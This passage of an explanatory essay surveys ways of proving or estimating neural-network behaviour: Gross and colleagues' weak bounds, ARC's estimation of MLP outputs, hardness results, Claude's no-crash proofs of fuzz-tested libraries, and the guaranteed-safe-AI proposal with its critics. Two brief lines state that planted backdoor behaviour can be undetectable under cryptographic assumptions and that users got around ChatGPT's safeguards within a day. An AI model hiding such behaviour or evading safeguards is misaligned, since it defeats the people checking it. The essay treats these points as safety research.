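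A harder objection is that some errors may have no structure to explain. Someone who knows that the model attends to the largest number and copies it understands almost everything important about it, yet the fast proofs based on this knowledge guarantee an accuracy of only about 70%. Gross and colleagues treat weak bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, which is partly fair, since they could describe the copying step, for example, but found no way to bound it without heavy computation. But if the remaining errors are just noise, there is nothing more to understand, and even a correct explanation will give a weak bound. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights. On this evidence, failure to find a short proof with a good bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, although finding one strongly supports it.

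### Estimating without proving

One way to avoid reasoning from the worst case is to give up certainty and assume that unexplained errors are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has pursued this idea. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate a network's average output from its parameters without running it on any input.

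For example, suppose a single neuron passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, and its input follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate made by averaging its outputs on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

When a layer has many neurons, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is again close to a normal distribution. The method can therefore work forward layer by layer, calculating each neuron's average and how the neurons vary together. It can also track *cumulants*, quantities that include corrections for the ways the true distribution differs from a normal one. Tracking more of them takes more computation but gives a better estimate if the layers are wide enough.

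Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with random parameters and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, their best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

The advantage is most useful for rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling has only about a 1% chance of producing an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs. ARC's method estimated probabilities this small with a typical error below 30%. A developer who could do this for a dangerous behaviour could train a model to avoid that behaviour without having observed it.

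So far, though, the method has outperformed sampling only on random networks, which do nothing useful. Training adds structure to a network that the calculation does not account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think estimates for trained networks will probably require information about the training process as well as the final parameters. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot. And because the guarantee covers the average error over random networks, it does not protect against a network designed to mislead the estimate.

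### Undecidability and hardness

People discussing whether a large model could be proved safe often cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can settle such a question for every program. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but a fixed network with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes after a known number of steps. Brute force can therefore decide any property of its outputs that a computer can check, although testing every input might take far too long to be practical. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, with no limit on time or storage, is closer to the arbitrary programs the theorem covers.

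Even in the general case, the theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and co-authors argued from the theory of computation that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, addresses press summaries that took this to mean that every complex AI system must have unintended consequences. It points out that if those summaries were right, there would be little reason to continue with formal verification, a well-established field.

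Other impossibility results depend on very strict definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, if "safe" means that it never makes a false claim and "generally intelligent" means that it always matches or exceeds human ability. This result does not rule out proving a narrower property of a particular network.

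Computational hardness is an obstacle to verifying fixed networks. Neurons can imitate the AND, OR and NOT gates of a logic circuit. A method that could quickly decide, for every network, whether any input produces a forbidden output could therefore quickly solve every logic puzzle such a circuit can express. Such a method would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. But this hardness concerns the worst possible networks. The models that pick the largest of 20 numbers have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, yet their structure made a useful proof possible in two minutes.

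The worst case can matter if someone has deliberately hidden behaviour in a model, because under cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can detect some kinds of planted behaviour (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024).

### Proofs about ordinary code

Properties of ordinary software can be proved even when the number of possible inputs is enormous. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project was a collaboration with the company Theorem and included Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, the first two listed authors on the transformer proofs.

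The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Each fuzz test already contains the simple standard that the program should not crash on any input. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal statements and Claude proved them, writing about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

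There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs of that size, far more than the language model's 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. The proofs succeed because programmers wrote the code in steps that have a purpose. For example, a loop might read a file one byte at a time and stop when its position reaches the file's length. The position starts within the file, and each step either moves it forward by one or stops the loop, so the program never reads past the end, whatever the file's length or content. Nobody built checks like this into a trained network, so to make a similar argument, researchers first have to find a regularity in its parameters and then show that it always holds.

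Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification was long too expensive for almost everyone. Language models suit the work because their mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. People therefore need to trust only the checker and understand the statement it checked, without having to trust Claude or read its 180 million lines.

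That statement can be much weaker than it sounds. Claude found a vulnerability in libexpat, among other projects, which reads XML files. A proof that such a program never crashes does not show that it reads the files correctly. Claude could prove more about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, because a published standard defines what zlib should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to choosing the specification and the model of the computer. Their employer sells help with this work, but the point is sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, though he is optimistic about the field.

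### Guaranteed safe AI and the definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to the effects that AI systems have on the world. The group, which includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that tests are inadequate for systems that could do great damage. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

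- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road, the weather and other drivers, and the specification might rule out collisions. The verifier can check each proposed action instead of the network that proposed it, so nobody has to understand the network. This avoids the main difficulty that Gross and colleagues faced, but the guarantee then depends on the world model.

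Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and show how to allow for it. If the world model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a verified plan of n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability that a 1,000-step plan is safe is only 37%, so a strong guarantee about a long plan requires an extremely accurate world model.

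Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the model *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which interpretability tools do not yet provide. A measurable substitute, such as the number of injuries, might match people's judgements well until a capable system found ways to keep injuries low while doing other kinds of harm.

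They suggest that developers could write separate specifications for particular uses, combine several imperfect ones, or have AI systems look for cases in which two proposed definitions conflict. Developers could also begin with tasks that need no general definition of harm, such as building a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't produce certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would show that the machine checks every order against the list.

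Critics think that the proposal becomes unrealistic once it goes beyond such lists. To prove that a machine will never make *any* harmful sequence, the verifier would need a model of what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the required biological knowledge to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

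Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and on some idea of what the system should do, and that theirs at least makes these explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof that uses a poor definition of harm guarantees only that the system meets that definition. The case for the proposal is therefore strongest where people already agree on a precise rule, such as keeping a drone out of a given airspace. A general-purpose assistant has no such rule, and a faster verifier would not provide one.
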